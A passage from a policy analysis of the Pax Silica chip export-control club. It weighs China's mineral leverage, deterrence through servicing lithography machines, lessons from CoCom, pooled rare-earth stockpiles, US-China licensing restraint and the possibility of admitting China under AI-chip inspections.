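The club's leverage is fading too. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. China already has about half of the world's capacity for mature chips. In December 2025 it began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. A member that joined mainly to keep China behind benefits less as China catches up. Waiting would help members only if their exposure to China's chokepoints fell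 faster than their benefit from the club.

The club's advantage should last longest in lithography, where Chinese companies make only about 1% of the equipment the country needs, according to CSIS.

### Would the club retaliate?

China depends on foreign companies for machines, spare parts and repairs, which gives the club a way to deter it. If China cut off mineral exports to the Netherlands, the members could together stop servicing the lithography machines already in Chinese factories. Those factories would lose output as the machines broke down, much as factories elsewhere would without yttrium. If both sides had enough to lose, neither would want to cut off the other first. The truce between Washington and Beijing works this way, since each has suspended a measure that it could bring back.

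That deterrence has protected the United States better than its allies. The United States kept its truce with China in 2026 while Japanese companies ran short of dysprosium and yttrium. The San Francisco signatories affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but they did not promise to respond if China punished one of them. China therefore has little reason to expect that it will lose access to American chips or Dutch machines if it puts pressure on Japan.

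The United States does have a selfish reason to respond. Japan processes Chinese rare earths and specialty metals for American defence, car and chip companies, so CSIS expects a long disruption in Japan to reach American factories. But that damage would take months to appear, while ending the truce would hurt American companies at once.

Deterrence also requires the club to keep selling something that it could stop selling. CSIS argues that the United States loses influence over China as it reduces its technology exports. A club that had already cut off chips, machines, parts and repairs would have no further penalty to threaten if China cut off minerals. Governments that want to hold China back as far as possible therefore need the tightest limits the club can enforce, while those that want to deter it need the club to keep selling older machines and spare parts and make clear which Chinese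 action would end those sales.

### Does punishment bring members together?

Chinese pressure may also help the club recruit members. Helberg told Seth that supply problems caused by China's controls had hurt Japan and several European countries. When India signed in February 2026, he said the two countries were saying "no to blackmail". India had faced a magnet shortage nine months earlier, and it joined mainly to reduce its dependence on China.

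The growth from seven members to 27 in less than a year fits this argument, but it is weak evidence that members would accept losses for each other. They gave up almost nothing by joining, and many wanted investment or access to American chips. India's record is mixed, since its companies accepted the Chinese ban on re-exports but its government then joined an American coalition. Governments under pressure have also often dealt with China bilaterally, as the EU did when it negotiated with Beijing over ASML's supplier Sindlhauser.

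A better test would be whether members gave up something to help a partner under pressure, for example by sending it dysprosium while their own manufacturers were short of it. There is no public example of this within Pax Silica.

Fear of China can also lead club members to compete with each other. Jeffrey Bean, a technology policy fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned in Business Standard that if every country tries to build the same refining industry, they will probably all fail. Ten countries with one small refinery each might have higher costs than two countries with large refineries that supply the rest.

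### A club that lasts by staying loose

The most likely outcome may be a weak club that lasts. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, described Pax Silica to Business Standard as "a loose framework" for coordinating governments, companies and investors. Such a club easily meets the stability condition because a member gives up few sales, China has little reason to punish it for signing a statement, and there are hardly any rules to break. The benefit is also small, but even occasional access to investment and information can justify attending meetings.

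The number of members is therefore a poor measure of the club's strength. Binding chip controls depend on a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and each enforces its own laws. China's chokepoints matter mainly for this smaller group. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to choose between larger losses in China and the loss of American technology. They might follow the letter of the rules but grant exceptions, which would keep the group formally intact while weakening its controls.

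Pax Silica's loose form also limits what it can do about minerals. Refineries that lose money when Chinese prices fall need long commitments from members, and a member that can leave without penalty can also stop paying.

### What CoCom could take for granted

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. It began work in Paris around 1950 and closed in March 1994, by which time it had 17 members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members agreed on common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and any member could block an exception that another wanted.

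CoCom's main target, the Soviet Union, had much less to withhold than China does. When it cut sales of manganese and chrome ore to the United States in the late 1940s, American steelmakers bought more from countries such as India, Turkey and South Africa. Western factories did not rely on Soviet parts or refined materials the way chip factories rely on Chinese ones today. The possible loss in the stability condition was therefore small for most members.

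Members also got more help from their partners. The United States protected Western Europe and Japan militarily and gave them economic aid, and a 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Members still disagreed. In 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, and others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments refused, partly because they wanted the gas, and the United States lifted its sanctions within months. Allied unity was at its weakest in that dispute, when the Soviet Union had something valuable to sell.

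CoCom also had trouble catching cheats. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales came to light only years later. The club relied on a heavy penalty to make up for this poor detection, with the US Congress barring both companies' products from the American market for three years.

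CoCom shows that a club can last four decades without a treaty and survive open disputes by relaxing some of its rules. It is weaker evidence that a strict chip club could do the same, because no CoCom member risked losing 99% of the world's supply of an important material.

### Pooled insurance

A shared stockpile would directly reduce the loss from a cutoff, and it would be cheap compared with that loss. By the IEA's estimate, a year's reserve of magnet rare earths would cost less than the State Department hopes to put into the Pax Silica Fund. A reserve for chipmaking would need more yttrium and tungsten gas and fewer ordinary magnets.

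China's licensing rules make pooling difficult, because a Dutch company that sent Chinese dysprosium to a Japanese one in an emergency could lose its own supply. Most of the pool would have to come from outside China, and Japan would have to give up some of its priority claim on Lynas's heavy rare earths. Japan might agree if partners covered more of its needs in other materials, since it has suffered most from Chinese restrictions.

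The members would also have to trust each other in a crisis. A government with the reserve on its territory might keep the metal for its own factories. Storing part of the reserve in each country and fixing the shares in advance would reduce that risk. Payments could have a set trigger, such as a member receiving less than half of its usual Chinese supply for two months, so that nobody would have to prove that Beijing intended harm. But members with good insurance might spend less on new suppliers, so the pool should pay less to those that do nothing to reduce their dependence.

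### Reciprocal restraint

Washington and Beijing could also lower the chance of a cutoff by agreeing on limits to export controls. CSIS suggests they negotiate standards for adding goods to control lists, listing and delisting companies, checking end users and applying rules abroad. It argues that the United States should return to using controls only for national security, because trading them away has damaged their credibility with allies and adversaries.

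Any promise on licences would need numbers that both sides can check, which China's summit promises on rare earths lacked. The two governments could commit to deciding civilian applications within 60 days and publishing how many they refuse. Faster decisions would also help American exporters. In a CSIS survey of chip and IT companies in March 2026, 56% said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

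An agreement on restraint between the United States and China would not automatically protect US allies. China could keep its promises to the United States and still put pressure on Japan, as it did in 2026. Allies would benefit only if the agreement covered them or if the United States treated pressure on them as a breach. In return, China would want limits on new US chip controls, which Congress might refuse. A narrow agreement on licence deadlines and advance notice is therefore more realistic than one on what each country may control.

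### Admitting China

Admitting China would remove its reason to break up the club, but it would also end most of the club's benefit to members who want to keep China's AI industry behind. If the members instead want to prevent dangerous AI development everywhere, China's entry would make the club more useful, because the largest outsider would then follow the same rules and could use its mineral exports to put more pressure on countries that refused.

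China would probably ask for access to advanced chips in return. The members could grant access for monitored uses, as in the proposals that treat chips as both a reward and a penalty, but monitoring would require inspections inside Chinese data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first and relying more on tamper-resistant hardware later. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to anything close to this.

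The voting rules would matter as much as the inspections. Wassenaar takes about three years on average to adopt or revise a control, according to CSIS, and Russia can block any proposal because it is a member. If a club that included China worked by consensus, China could stop new chip controls without withholding any minerals. To prevent that, the existing members could keep decisions about their own exports in a smaller group and admit China only to a separate agreement on AI safety. But China would still face chip controls it had no vote on, and would have little reason to give up its own controls on minerals.
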